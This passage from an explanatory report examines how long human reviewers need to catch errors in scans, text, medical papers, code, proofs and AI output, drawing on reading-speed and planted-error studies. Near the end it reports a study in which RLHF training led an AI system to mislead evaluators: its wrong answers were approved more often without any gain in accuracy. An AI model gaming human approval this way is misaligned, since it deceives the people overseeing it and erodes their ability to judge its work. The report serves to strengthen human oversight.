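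In the drift diffusion model, a single change could produce both effects. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* describes rarity as moving the starting point of the evidence total towards the "no target" limit. In the earlier case, with a drift of 0.5 and limits at 2, the reviewer errs on 12% of items of either kind and takes 3.0 seconds on average. If the total starts halfway to the approval limit, misses rise to 36%, false alarms fall to 3%, and the average decision on a sound item takes 1.7 seconds.

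This simple version also implies that people should answer "present" faster when nearly every bag contains a target. Wolfe and Van Wert tested this with targets in 98% of bags. False alarms rose but "present" answers did not speed up, according to their abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (2010). Searchers still have to find something before calling it a target, no matter how strongly they expect one. Wolfe and Van Wert therefore proposed two separate limits, one for how much evidence identifies an item as a target and another for how long to keep looking.

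Fleck and Mitroff proposed a third cause, habit. After hundreds of displays without a target, people may press "absent" before they can stop themselves. Twenty people searched for tools among pictures of toys, birds and other objects, and half of the participants could press a key to reverse their previous answer. Without that key, people missed 10% of targets when half the displays contained a target and 31% when 2% did. With it, they missed 4% and 10%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

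Many of these people therefore knew they had just missed a target. In the figures for people without the key, however, a premature press looks the same as a strict criterion, because d′ is about 3.7 at both levels of rarity while c rises from 0.6 to 1.4. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that habit explains misses in radiology, where a reader spends far longer on an image than the three seconds or less that their participants took. Habit is a more plausible explanation for misses in luggage screening.

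### What slowing down did and did not repair

Wolfe's group tested whether haste caused the misses by showing people warnings, called "speeding tickets", when they answered "absent" too quickly. The warnings slowed these answers by about 700 milliseconds, but people still missed many of the targets. Fleck and Mitroff object that participants may have delayed their search, or been too busy judging the time to search properly.

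Results with enforced delays are mixed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists a delay before answering among the remedies that failed to eliminate the effect. Caruso and colleagues, however, cite work in which delays weakened the shift in criterion. Even showing people which parts of the display they had not yet looked at did not make them search more thoroughly.

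Changing the question worked better than adding time. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment in which people picked the item that most resembled the target instead of saying whether a target was there, and the low-prevalence effect disappeared. It came back when other researchers added a second step, asking people whether the item they had picked was a target. At least in those displays, people could find the right item and then fail to report it.

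Becker and colleagues also added displays containing known targets to the task, as airports insert artificial threat images into luggage scans. People then found more of the rare targets and spent 2.99 seconds, up from 2.76, on displays without one. An eye-tracking experiment suggested that the added displays drew people's eyes towards items resembling the inserted targets, rather than making them inspect more items.

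Time still matters for some misses. *Errors in visual search* found that people miss clearly visible targets almost at random, and concluded that little except more time and attention is likely to help. A second look has a fair chance of catching such a target. People tend to miss the same faint targets repeatedly, but drawing attention to those targets helped somewhat.

### From reading times to a minimum

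The eye-movement figures suggest that a reader needs about 7 to 20 seconds to look over a whole chest X-ray, and longer to judge what they find. For CT scans, the evidence supports minutes rather than seconds, but no experiment has found how short a reading can be and still be useful. Obaro and colleagues propose at least 20 minutes for a bowel scan, based on the average time for the first scan of the day at the faster hospital, not on a test of shorter readings.

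An average is also a poor target, because reading times are uneven. The German examinations tagged as normal had a median reading time of 16 seconds but a mean of 39, so the slower half must have averaged more than a minute. A radiologist who spent exactly 39 seconds on every image would match the mean but cut short many cases that needed longer.

Sorting by AI also makes an old average misleading. Examinations not tagged as normal took 67 seconds on average, and all the examinations together about 51. If the clinic stopped reading the tagged ones but still allowed 51 seconds per examination, its radiologists would have about a quarter less time than before for the remaining, harder ones.

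## Reading-speed measurements: how long a file takes to read

Many reviews involve text, such as a loan file, a medical record or an AI-written summary. An expert can get a useful impression of a mammogram in half a second, but readers take in text only a few words at a time. A file's length therefore sets a minimum time for reading all of it. Psychologists have been timing readers for more than a century.

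### How fast adults read

In *How many words do we read per minute?*, Brysbaert combined 190 studies of silent reading from 1901 to 2019, with 18,573 participants. The average was 238 words a minute, which Brysbaert gives as the rate for English non-fiction, with 260 for fiction. Most adults read non-fiction at 175 to 300 words a minute and fiction at 200 to 320. Reading aloud is slower, at 183 words a minute.

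A typical study times people reading a text of known length, then asks a few easy questions to check that they read it. The 18 studies that asked no questions had a slightly higher average, 265 words per minute. Many tests last only a minute or two, and Brysbaert wondered whether people read faster in them than they could sustain. Short tests gave more scattered results than long ones, but not faster speeds.

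The fiction figure is based on much less data. Brysbaert asked 48 keen readers to time themselves reading one whole book each, and with so few people the true average could be anywhere from 235 to 285 words per minute. But adjusting the non-fiction speed for word length gives almost the same figure. English words average 4.6 letters in non-fiction and 4.2 in fiction, so 238 words per minute for non-fiction becomes 238 × 4.6/4.2 = 261 for fiction.

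Most participants in the 190 studies were university students reading in their first language. In one study that also tested people from outside the university, the students averaged 248 words a minute and the others 218. Brysbaert left out proofreading experiments, so these are rates for following a text, not checking it.

### Why the older figure was too high

Textbooks long gave the normal reading speed as 300 words a minute. Much of the evidence for that figure came from easy material or unusually good readers. In 1901 Huey timed twenty students on single pages of an interesting novel and got 321 and 355 words a minute in two rounds. Tinker used texts at primary-school level and got rates a little above 300.

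A table that Rayner published in 1978 lists ten skilled readers who averaged 308 words per minute. According to Brysbaert, they appear to have been undergraduates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a highly selective university. Two larger studies that Rayner co-wrote a few years earlier gave rates of 190 to 265 words per minute. Rayner and four colleagues reprinted the 1978 table in a 2016 review of speed reading.

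### What limits the rate

In *So Much to Read, So Little Time*, Rayner and colleagues explain why nobody can read more than 1,000 words a minute without a severe loss of understanding. The eyes stop about four times a second, as they do when searching a scan, and the reader takes in print only during the stops. Brysbaert quotes a rough calculation by Seidenberg, in which the reader sees seven or eight letters clearly at each stop. Seven letters a stop comes to 1,680 letters a minute, or 280 words, counting each word as five letters and a space.

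A computer can remove the need for eye movements by flashing words one after another in the same place. Brysbaert describes an experiment by Rubin and Turano that presented paragraphs of about a hundred words this way. Six of nine people could follow them at 1,652 words a minute, the fastest speed tested, and answer at least three of four questions. With ordinary paragraphs, the median speed was 790 words a minute.

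People cannot keep up such speeds. Another group read a chapter of an Orwell novel as flashed words for more than twenty minutes, with a button to pause the text. They averaged about 200 words a minute and understood less than people who read it in the book.

Over longer stretches, reading speed seems to be limited by how fast people can understand language. Kuperman, Kyröläinen and colleagues (2021), in *A Lingering Question Addressed*, had the same people read texts silently and listen to matched recordings at different speeds. Listening comprehension held up at 270 words a minute and fell steeply at 315. The participants read silently at an average of 269 words a minute, about as fast as they could follow speech.

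### What speed readers and skimmers lose

Speed-reading courses have been sold as a way around these limits since at least 1959, when Evelyn Wood introduced the Reading Dynamics programme. Rayner and colleagues found a trade-off between speed and comprehension, and suggested that people can read faster and still understand the text well only by improving their language skills.

Brysbaert describes a 1982 experiment by Carver in which people read or heard 100-word passages at rates from about 80 to 500 words a minute. They understood less of each passage as the rate rose, but the amount they understood per minute was greatest at about 300 words a minute. Someone with many files to review may therefore take in more per hour by reading a little faster, while understanding less of each one.

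In *One page of text*, Strukelj and Niehorster (2018) had 60 Swedish speakers read 146-word texts under different instructions and answer five multiple-choice questions on each. When told to skim, people spent about 43% less time than in normal reading and answered 0.7 fewer questions correctly. When told to read thoroughly, they spent about 32% more time than in normal reading and answered 0.35 more correctly.

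Skimmers mainly retain the gist. *Reading and skimming clinical information* (Soltan, Warrington and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier research which found that skimming harms comprehension of details most. Skimming is therefore a poor way to review a document if the fault is a wrong dose or date in otherwise sensible text.

Soltan and colleagues also recorded the eye movements of medical students reading clinical texts. On short patient descriptions, 28 students averaged 202 words a minute when reading for comprehension and 471 when skimming. In a separate experiment, 20 students read single statements, some of them false, such as a claim that type 2 diabetes causes "panda eyes".

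| Average time per statement | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Careful reading, first pass | 2.26 seconds | 2.24 seconds |
| Careful reading, re-reading | 1.70 seconds | 2.11 seconds |
| Skimming, first pass | 1.82 seconds | 1.86 seconds |
| Skimming, re-reading | 0.45 seconds | 0.53 seconds |

False statements did not slow the students on the first pass, even when they were reading carefully. Careful readers did spend longer re-reading false statements than true ones. Skimming cut re-reading by about three-quarters, and the small difference that remained among skimmers could easily be chance. The experiment didn't ask students whether the statements were true, so it doesn't show how often they noticed false ones, and with 20 participants it could have missed a modest effect. Still, it suggests that hurried readers give up most of the re-reading, which is when a false claim starts to cause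 trouble.

### Reading and scanning

Brysbaert found little support for Carver's belief that people read in five "gears": 138 words a minute for memorising, 200 for learning, 300 for ordinary reading, 450 for skimming and 650 for scanning. If Carver were right, a reviewer could read faster by changing gear and still cover everything. The people who timed themselves over a whole book formed a single cluster around 260 words a minute, with no sign of separate groups at 200 and 300. People do slow to about 100 words a minute when they expect to have to recall a text, but they do this by rereading parts of it, not by reading in a different way.

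The only clear change comes when people scan a text for a particular word instead of trying to understand it. Their eyes jump farther and stop more briefly, and rare words slow them down less, which suggests that they are matching words by appearance rather than meaning.

Brysbaert suggests that skimmers alternate between reading some parts normally and scanning or skipping others, rather than reading everything in a distinct, faster way, though nobody has tested this properly. If this is right, skimmers will probably miss any fault in a part they skip.

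### Reading times for a notice, a file and a record

The table assumes 500 words to a page. The last column uses the speed that Rayner and colleagues ruled out for reading with proper understanding.

| Material | At 238 words a minute | At 300 | At 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50-word notice | 13 seconds | 10 seconds | 3 seconds |
| One-page summary | 2.1 minutes | 1.7 minutes | 30 seconds |
| 10-page file | 21 minutes | 17 minutes | 5 minutes |
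| 100-page record | 3.5 hours | 2.8 hours | 50 minutes |

At 238 words a minute, a person reads about four words in one second and 40 in ten seconds, so ten seconds is not quite enough to read the notice.

Harder language makes these times longer. To adjust for it, Brysbaert multiplies 238 words a minute by 4.6 and divides by the text's average word length in letters. This gives 203 words a minute for passages with an average word length of 5.4 letters, but in the experiment Brysbaert uses as an example, people read the difficult texts at only 182. At that speed, the 10-page file takes 27 minutes. At the medical students' 202 words a minute, it would take 25 minutes, although they may have slowed down partly because a question about a detail followed every text.

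A script-like font made the medical students spend about 10% longer looking at the text when they read carefully. Naming the diagnosis before a list of symptoms reduced their reading time by about 14%. An AI system's verdict at the top of a file might speed up reading in the same way, but Soltan and colleagues did not test whether readers who had seen a diagnosis would notice if it was wrong.

Reading in a second language can take slightly longer or much longer. Brysbaert cites a finding that Dutch speakers with reasonably good English read a novel 17% more slowly in English than in Dutch. Japanese students with at least six years of English lessons read 139 words a minute if they understood the text well and 61 if they did not. At 61 words a minute, the 10-page file takes 82 minutes.

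People read about as fast on modern screens as on paper, though they understand slightly more on paper. These rates don't apply to tables, because Brysbaert included only ordinary running text. The time needed for a page of numbers depends more on how many of them the reviewer has to compare than on how many words surround them.

### What a short reading time proves

A review can be too short for the reviewer to have read the whole file. A reviewer who approves an unfamiliar 10-page file of 5,000 words after four minutes would have had to read 1,250 words a minute, which is too fast for ordinary understanding. Ten minutes would require 500 words a minute, which Tinker called very fast even for easy material. Eighteen minutes is less than the average reader's 21, but it would not show whether the reviewer read it all, because many people read at the required 278 words a minute. These readers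 are not necessarily careless, since fast readers tend to understand texts at least as well as slow ones.

The reasoning is less reliable when the text is only a few words long. In a French experiment that Brysbaert cites, people could repeat sentences such as "all dogs are animals" after seeing them for between 15 and 115 milliseconds, because a sentence that short fits into memory at a glance. Researchers who discard survey answers as too fast to be genuine have to allow for this when they set their time limits.

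A reviewer who had too little time to read the whole file may still have read the one line that mattered. If a loan depends on income, ten seconds may be enough to find the figure and see that it is below the limit. People read differently when they know what they are looking for. *Decoding Reading Goals from Eye Movements* (2024) cites three studies in which readers who had a question in advance moved their eyes differently from ordinary readers, particularly just before, within and just after the passage that answered it. *Decoding Open-Ended Information Seeking Goals from Eye Movements in Reading* (2025) notes that the effect depends on how relevant each part of the text is to the question. A targeted search helps only with faults that the reviewer thought to look for. It is little help in confirming that a medical record nowhere mentions an allergy, because that requires going through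 the whole record.

A long reading time proves even less, because the file may have been open on the screen without anyone reading it. Brysbaert describes a study of 298 students who read a textbook chapter in a laboratory or at home. The laboratory group took 34 minutes and the home group took 69. Both did equally well on a quiz, although the home group took it later and may have forgotten more. In another study, people reported that their minds had wandered during 36% of sentences in easy texts and 42% in difficult ones. They spent almost a second longer on the sentences where their minds wandered and were less likely to answer questions about them correctly.

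How much readers gain from extra time also depends on how they use it. In a study of people who had to summarise a text afterwards, those who read straight through at 231 words a minute scored 77%, while those who read straight through at 133 scored 66%. People who took about as long as the slower group but kept returning to the places where a new topic began scored 83%.

Looking for one kind of fault can make readers understand less of the content. Strukelj and Niehorster told people to check some texts for spelling errors. On those texts, people took about 29% longer than in normal reading but did as badly on the comprehension questions as when they skimmed.

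## Planted-error experiments in manuscripts, spreadsheets and code

Strukelj and Niehorster asked people to check texts for spelling but could not tell how well anyone did, because the texts contained no spelling errors. To measure this, an experimenter has to plant known errors in the material, let reviewers work at their own pace or a set one, and count how many errors they find.

Questions about the content can't replace counting the planted errors that reviewers catch. Someone who reads a report of a medical trial may correctly recall which treatment worked better without noticing that the patients chose their own treatment, which makes the comparison unreliable. The experimenter also knows how many errors were planted, and so can calculate the fraction caught. Requiring reviewers to say what is wrong prevents them from scoring well by rejecting everything.

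People who know they are in a planted-error experiment may look harder than usual, and they typically encounter far more errors than in ordinary work. The catch rate could be lower where errors are rare, as with rare targets in luggage screening.

### Proofreading for two kinds of error

In *Task effects reveal cognitive flexibility responding to frequency and predictability*, Schotter, Bicknell and colleagues (2014) tracked the eye movements of 96 young adults as they read 90 sentences for meaning and then proofread another 90, a third of which contained an error. Half of the participants looked for misspellings that were not words, such as "trcak" for "track". The other half looked for wrong words that a spell checker would accept, such as "trial" for "trail" in "on the trial behind the high school". After each wrong answer, the word "INCORRECT!" appeared for three seconds.

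| | Non-words ("trcak") | Wrong words ("trial") |
|---|---|---|
| Time per sentence when reading | 2.7 seconds | 3.0 seconds |
| Time per sentence when proofreading | 3.0 seconds | 4.3 seconds |
| Catch rate | 89% | 81% |
| False-alarm rate | 2% | 3–4% |
| d′ | 3.05 | 2.53 |

Looking for non-words added about 10% to the time per sentence, and looking for wrong words added 45%. The people looking for wrong words slowed from 304 to 226 words per minute, which corresponds to 35% more time per word, but an average of speeds gives less weight to the slowest readers than an average of times. They spent more time than the people looking for non-words and still caught fewer errors, because their task was harder.

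The eye movements suggest why. People looked at a non-word for 375 milliseconds before moving on, compared with 240 for a correct word in ordinary reading, so they often noticed the error at once. They looked at a wrong word for 330 milliseconds at first, but returned to it 46% of the time, compared with 28% for non-words. Schotter and colleagues suggest that people waited to judge an odd word until they had seen what followed, since "on the trial" would have been fine if the next word had been "course".

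Checking also takes time on text without errors. People looking for non-words read common words as fast as before and slowed down only on rarer ones, whose spelling is harder to confirm. People looking for wrong words slowed down on common words too, since any word could be the wrong one.

According to *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults*, people find spelling errors more easily than errors of grammar or meaning, which can be found only by reading several words or sentences together. Background noise makes errors of meaning harder to find but does not affect the search for spelling errors.

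Reading a text beforehand may help or hurt proofreading. *Lexical Stress and Linguistic Predictability Influence Proofreading Behavior* describes experiments in which people proofread a passage faster and more accurately if they had already read it, and another in which familiarity made them miss more errors. So a reviewer can't count on a second pass through a file being better than the first.

### Flaws planted in medical papers

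In the late 1990s Fiona Godlee of the *BMJ*, a British medical journal, and two colleagues inserted eight errors into a paper that the journal was about to publish and sent it to 420 of its reviewers. *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers* (1998) reports that the 221 who sent back reviews commented on about two of the errors on average. Hiding the authors' names or asking reviewers to sign their reviews made no significant difference to that number.

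A larger trial at the same journal also recorded how long reviewers worked. For *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), Schroter, Black and colleagues disguised three published reports of randomised trials and planted nine major and five minor errors in each. Just over 600 reviewers agreed to take part. After reviewing the first paper, one group attended a day of training, another received a package to study at home, and the rest got neither. Reviewers received the second paper two to three months after the training and the third about six months after that. They knew that the papers were part of a study, and the journal gave them three weeks for each.

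*What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports that reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, a catch rate of 29% to 33%. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* reports that trained reviewers spent an average of 117 minutes per review and untrained ones 108.5, so they were not rushing. Times varied widely, with a standard deviation of more than an hour in the trained group.

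Reviewers did much better at judging the paper as a whole. Even among those without training, 76% recommended rejecting the second paper, which was the right verdict, although they had found only 2.1 of its nine major errors on average. Whether two hours were enough therefore depends on what the editor wanted from the review. They were usually enough to establish that the paper was bad, but far from enough for a list of what was wrong with it. (All three papers were bad, so the trial has no false-alarm rate, and some of these reviewers might have rejected a sound paper too.)

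Some reviewers may also have stopped looking once they had found enough to reject the paper. One reviewer of a *BMJ* paper with eight planted errors described doing this in a letter to Times Higher Education. The reviewer had listed three fatal flaws and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted a fuller list. An experimenter counting errors would have recorded five misses. But stopping early can't explain all the missed errors, because the reviewers in the larger trial who did not recommend rejection found fewer errors than those who did. Fewer than 40% of them noticed the flaw that reviewers found most often, a biased method of assigning patients to treatments.

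### Errors in spreadsheets

Spreadsheets are closer to the files that many offices review, and an experimenter can plant errors in them in the same way. The counts can also show how much extra reviewers would help. If students working alone find 63% of the errors planted in a spreadsheet, and groups of three find 83%, counting every error that at least one member found, then two extra reviewers raise the share found by 20 percentage points.

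If each of the three students had a 63% chance of finding any given error, independently of the others, a group would miss only 0.37³, or 5%, of the errors. In this example the groups miss 17%, probably because some errors are hard for nearly everyone to find, so a second or third review of the same kind helps less with those than with the rest.

### How many lines of code an hour

Software engineers have set speed limits for reviews since long before AI wrote code. *An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality* (Paulk, 2005) lists a typical set of rules for formal inspections, in which several colleagues study a program separately and then go through it together. Each inspector should prepare at about 100 lines of code an hour and never faster than 200, which allows 18 seconds a line. The meeting should cover about 125 lines an hour, with a limit of 250, and last no more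 than two hours.

Most of the evidence for such limits comes from real defects rather than planted ones. Researchers compare the defects a review found with those found later, for instance in testing. The total leaves out defects that nobody has found yet, so true catch rates are probably lower than published ones.

Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, analysed two sets of programs (371 and 246) from a course that teaches programmers to review their own work before testing it. Slower reviews removed a larger share of the defects, even after the researchers allowed for differences in the programmers' ability. Reviews at 200 lines an hour or less found more than half of the defects in code and nearly two-thirds of those in designs. The reviewers had written the programs themselves and already knew what the code was for, so a stranger would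 presumably need longer to review it.

A study at Cisco covered far more code but is harder to interpret. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* describes 2,500 reviews by 50 developers over ten months. Reviewers who went faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour found fewer defects per thousand lines, and according to the article, anyone reviewing more than 1,000 lines an hour is probably not looking at the code at all. Smart Bear, which sold Cisco the reviewing software, did the analysis.

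Nobody knew how many defects the code contained, so a low count could mean a careless review or clean code. Another problem is that review speed and defects per thousand lines are both calculated from the size of the change. Suppose two half-hour reviews each find five defects, one in a change of 100 lines and the other in a change of 1,000. The first review has a speed of 200 lines an hour and finds 50 defects per thousand lines, while the second has a speed of 2,000 lines an hour and finds five per thousand. If large changes get about as much time as small ones, defects per thousand lines will therefore tend to fall as speed rises, whatever the reviewers missed.

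One of Paulk's datasets goes against the rule. In 162 code inspections at an organisation with very strict quality controls, those that exceeded the recommended speed found 72% of the defects, while those that kept to it found 61%. The difference could be due to chance. Inspectors may also have gone faster through code whose faults were easy to see. Paulk suspected that the organisation had so many other checks that a hasty inspection did little harm.

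Across all the data, Paulk found that slower reviews generally caught more defects, but saw no sign of a best speed. Paulk suggests that the recommended rate should depend on the individual or on a comparison of costs, including the cost of repairing a defect later. Lijo's formula for the best checking time uses the same kind of comparison.

### When the code comes from an AI system

All of these speeds come from reviews of code that people wrote. An AI coding tool can produce 2,000 lines at once, which would take ten hours to review at 200 lines an hour and four hours at 500. AgileConnection advises against reviewing for more than 60 to 90 minutes at a stretch, so the ten-hour review would take seven to ten sittings. AI-written code may also need more or less time per line, because its mistakes may be of a different kind.

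One result from Cisco is relevant to the explanations that AI tools often supply with their code. In about 15% of the reviews, the author had added notes to guide the reviewer, and these reviews found hardly any defects. The authors may have found their own mistakes while writing the notes, or the reviewers may have only checked that the code did what the notes described, without asking whether it should. The analysts read 300 of these reviews and favoured the first explanation, because many reviewers had disputed the notes and looked at other parts of the program.

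Reviewers' comments can show that they were thinking, but not what they overlooked. A planted-error experiment could settle whether notes affect how many errors reviewers catch, by inserting the same errors into code with and without notes. The answer might also differ for code written by AI, since a tool that writes a fluent explanation has not necessarily rechecked its code as a human author might.

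### Checking time as a multiple of reading time

Direct comparisons of checking and reading exist only for short texts.

| Task | Checking time ÷ reading time | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Finding non-words in single sentences | 1.1 | 89% |
| Finding wrong words in single sentences | 1.45 | 81% |
| Checking the spelling of a 146-word page | 1.3 | No errors planted |

These ratios are low because everything needed to find the error is on the screen and the reader knows what type of error to expect. On the full page, people spent less time per word towards the end when reading normally, but kept an almost even pace throughout when checking the spelling.

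The ratio for a scientific paper must be much higher. Reviewers in the *BMJ* trial spent 108.5 minutes, enough to read about 26,000 words at 238 words a minute, or several times the length of an ordinary journal article. Even so, they missed about 70% of the major errors, though some of that time presumably went on writing the report. There is no comparable figure for code because the inspection studies did not time anyone reading a program only to understand it.

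Multiplying a file's reading time by 1.1 or 1.45 therefore gives a reasonable estimate of the time needed to proofread it, but not of the time needed to judge whether its argument holds.

### When more time finds more errors

Neither *BMJ* trial set different time limits, so they can't show directly what reviewers would have found in an extra hour. The exponential law of search gives a rough estimate. Reviewers without training found 24% of the major errors in the second paper in about 110 minutes. If every error had the same chance of being found in each minute, another 110 minutes would raise the total to 42%, and finding 90% would take more than 15 hours. This estimate is optimistic because some errors were much harder to find than others, and reviewers find the easy ones first, which leaves the errors they are least likely to recognise for the later hours.

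For errors that reviewers don't recognise, knowledge may matter more than time. On the second paper, the two trained groups found an average of 3.14 and 2.96 major errors, and the untrained group found 2.13. Trained reviewers also took about eight minutes longer on average, though that difference could be due to chance. By the same law, eight more minutes would have added only about 0.14 errors, so most of the gain must have come from what the training taught reviewers or reminded them to look for.

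Training improved error detection modestly, but by the third paper the gain was no longer statistically clear, partly because the untrained reviewers had improved. Trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejection. On the second paper, 92% of the home-study group and 84% of the workshop group did so. The study had no sound paper for comparison, so some of that increase could reflect a lower threshold for rejection. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, examined ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that it may slightly improve error detection.

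All three groups spent less time on the third paper than on the earlier ones and found slightly more errors in it. This doesn't mean that working faster helped, because the papers differed and the reviewers who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer errors than those who stayed.

Reviewers can find some errors only with information from outside the document. Schroter and colleagues warn editors that reviewers are particularly likely to miss errors about the context of a study. A reviewer who doesn't know the earlier research may be unable to find such an error however long they study the manuscript, but might find it after half an hour in a library.

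A few reviewers in the trial searched and found the published articles on which the test papers were based. They could have found every planted change by comparing the two versions, without any special knowledge of medical trials. Schroter and colleagues report that some realised someone had deliberately spoiled the papers and looked harder for errors. Others assumed that an already published paper must be good.

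## Checking proofs and expert-level answers

Reviewers could rightly reject the spoiled medical papers after finding only a few of the errors. Approving a mathematical proof is harder, since the approval is correct only if every step holds. Each statement has to follow from earlier statements, definitions or known theorems. If step 12 is false, steps 13 to 100 may be unproven, however carefully the author worked them out, whereas a wrong date early in a report usually doesn't affect later pages.

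### How slips add up over a hundred steps

Suppose a proof has 100 steps, and a reader judges each one correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others. The chance of judging all 100 correctly is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

If the proof is sound, every slip is a false alarm, so the reader objects to at least one good step 63% of the time. If exactly one step is wrong, the reader catches it 99% of the time, but on average also objects to about one good step. The reader can take the time to settle each objection, or give the author the benefit of the doubt and risk accepting the wrong step.

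A reader who wants a 95% chance of judging all 100 steps correctly needs to be 99.95% accurate on each step. In the drift diffusion model, going from 99% to 99.95% accuracy takes about 70% more time per decision. Checking a step in a proof is far more complicated than the decisions that model describes, so the 70% figure is only a rough guide.

Authors make mistakes too. If each step independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, 63% of 100-step proofs contain a mistake. If a reader catches 70% of the wrong steps and the author fixes those, 26% of the proofs still contain a mistake. In practice, mistakes are related, because someone who misunderstands a definition may misjudge every step that uses it.

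### Two minutes on a short proof

Inglis and Alcock (2012), in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, tracked the eye movements of 12 research mathematicians and 18 first-year students as they judged six short proofs with no time limit. Three proofs contained clear mistakes, and the validity of the other three was debatable. The reported viewing times work out to about two minutes per proof in both groups. The longest proof has about 130 words, which would take half a minute to read as ordinary prose.

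| | Rejected proofs with clear mistakes | Rejected debatable proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians | 36 of 36 | 18 of 36 |
| Students | 26 of 54 | 28 of 54 |

Two minutes were enough for the mathematicians to reject every clearly faulty proof. The students took about as long but rejected the faulty proofs no more often than the debatable ones. As with the fingerprint examiners, how useful the time was depended on the reviewer.

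One of the faulty proofs relies on the false claim that any number one greater than a multiple of 4 must have a prime factor of the same form. The number 9 is a counterexample, because its only prime factor is 3, which is one less than a multiple of 4. The rest of the argument follows correctly from the claim, so a reader who checks only whether the lines fit together, and not whether the claim is true, will miss the error. All 12 mathematicians rejected the proof, but eight of the 18 students accepted it.

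The students and mathematicians spent similar amounts of time on formulas, but the mathematicians spent longer on the words between them. The mathematicians also moved their eyes between lines about 50% more often, mostly back and forth between neighbouring lines. Inglis and Alcock took this as a sign that the mathematicians were looking for the unstated reason why one line follows from the one before. In the proof about primes, the mathematicians made many more of these movements where a line needed such a reason than where it did not, and this difference was larger than among the students.

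### Whether mathematicians skim first

Radiologists get a useful impression of an image before they search it, and many mathematicians believe they do something similar with proofs. Weber interviewed eight mathematicians for a study published in 2008, and several said they read quickly through a proof to see its structure, then go back for the details. If they are right, even a brief look at a proof might guide a longer one.

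The eye movements did not fit this description. On average, the mathematicians first looked at the last line of a proof halfway through their reading time. Weber and Mejía-Ramos replied in 2013 that the average hid differences between readers. By their analysis, half the mathematicians finished a first read-through of one proof within 30% of their reading time.

Inglis and Alcock, in *Skimming*, objected that this analysis counted a single glance at the last line as a read-through. One mathematician's eyes landed there after 0.6% of the reading time and did not return until 51% had passed. A blink or head movement can produce such a glance. When Inglis and Alcock plotted every eye movement, they found that no one had finished a first reading of that proof in much less than 30% of the reading time, which is slow for a skim.

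Both sides agreed that the proofs might have been too short to need skimming. *Watching Mathematicians Read Mathematics* (Inglis and Alcock, 2018) therefore had ten mathematicians each read a research paper of their choice, from 4 to 53 pages long. They took 17 to 65 minutes, and none of them skimmed the paper first, which the researchers defined as reaching its last third within the first third of the reading time. In an earlier survey, 92% of mathematicians said they often skimmed proofs in respected journals before reading them line by line.

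Either mathematicians are wrong about their own habits, or they mean something much slower by "skimming". Inglis and Alcock suggest that the whole session, up to an hour long, might count as a skim, with a line-by-line reading on another day. Participants were told to read as if preparing a short summary for a database, so their reading times don't measure how long it takes to check the papers. One participant did not understand the introduction and got little further than the first few pages, although their recorded reading time would be long.

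Panse, Alcock and Inglis (2018), in *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension*, found negligible differences in eye movements between checking a proof and reading to understand it. Proofreaders did slow down when looking for wrong words. The difference may be that anyone trying to understand a proof is already testing its steps.

### When experts disagree about validity

The mathematicians in the 2012 study split 7 to 5, 5 to 7 and 6 to 6 on the three debatable proofs. Some may have noticed problems that others missed, in which case more time or a short conversation would probably have settled the disagreement. Others based their judgments on questions that rereading could not answer. One proof used properties of the number e without stating definitions of e or the logarithm, and one mathematician thought the argument probably worked but could not tell what it assumed.

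A larger study, *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues, 2013), found the same kind of split. Its 109 participating mathematicians disagreed substantially about whether to accept one calculus argument. Applied mathematicians were more likely to accept it than pure mathematicians, and those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it.

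Mathematicians seem to disagree less often about ordinary proofs. *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof* (Weber and Czocher, 2019) reports that 94 mathematicians strongly agreed that typical proofs using standard methods were valid. They disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one, and knew that colleagues might see these differently.

In interviews for *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof*, nine mathematicians judged identical arguments differently depending on whether they thought a colleague or a student had written them. This may be reasonable, since a gap that a colleague could easily fill may hide a student's misunderstanding. *Why and how mathematicians read proofs* (Weber and Mejia-Ramos, 2011) lists trust in others who have read the proof as one way mathematicians become convinced. A reviewer who relies on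 that trust can approve a proof quickly, but the approval adds little to what the earlier readers found.

### Judging answers against the clock

The participants in these studies could take as long as they liked. Two experiments with AI systems from earlier in the decade show what people miss when their time is limited.

Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2022) built *QuALITY*, a set of multiple-choice questions about stories and articles that take around twenty minutes to read. To find questions that require careful reading, they gave some people 45 seconds to search the text and answer. On about half the questions, most of these people chose wrongly, although people with unlimited time could find the right answer. That share overstates how often a quick look fails in general, because the researchers encouraged writers to produce questions that quick readers would get wrong. Still, someone who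 has only searched a document for keywords may not be able to judge an answer about it reliably.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people between three and ten minutes to judge whether an AI system's answers were correct. The system answered reading questions from *QuALITY* and programming problems, before and after training that rewarded it for answers people rated highly. The training did not make it better at the tasks. But with the same amount of time to review, people approved its wrong answers more often after the training, by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems. A minimum review time measured on one AI system may therefore be too short for its successor, even if the successor makes no more mistakes.

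Both studies used models that are now several generations old, so their accuracy figures are a poor guide to today's systems. The best model Pang and colleagues tested answered 55% of the questions correctly, compared with about 94% for people with enough time. By 2025, researchers were testing AI on work that takes professionals most of a day.

### How review time limits the time AI can save

In *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI gave AI models tasks from 44 occupations and had experts compare the results with professionals' work. A professional took 404 minutes on average to do a task, and an expert took 109 minutes to review a result. OpenAI's GPT-5 took less than five minutes to do a task, and about 39% of its results were at least as good as the professional's.

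If a person does the task by hand whenever the AI's result falls short, the average time is

AI's time + review time + share of failures × time to do the task by hand

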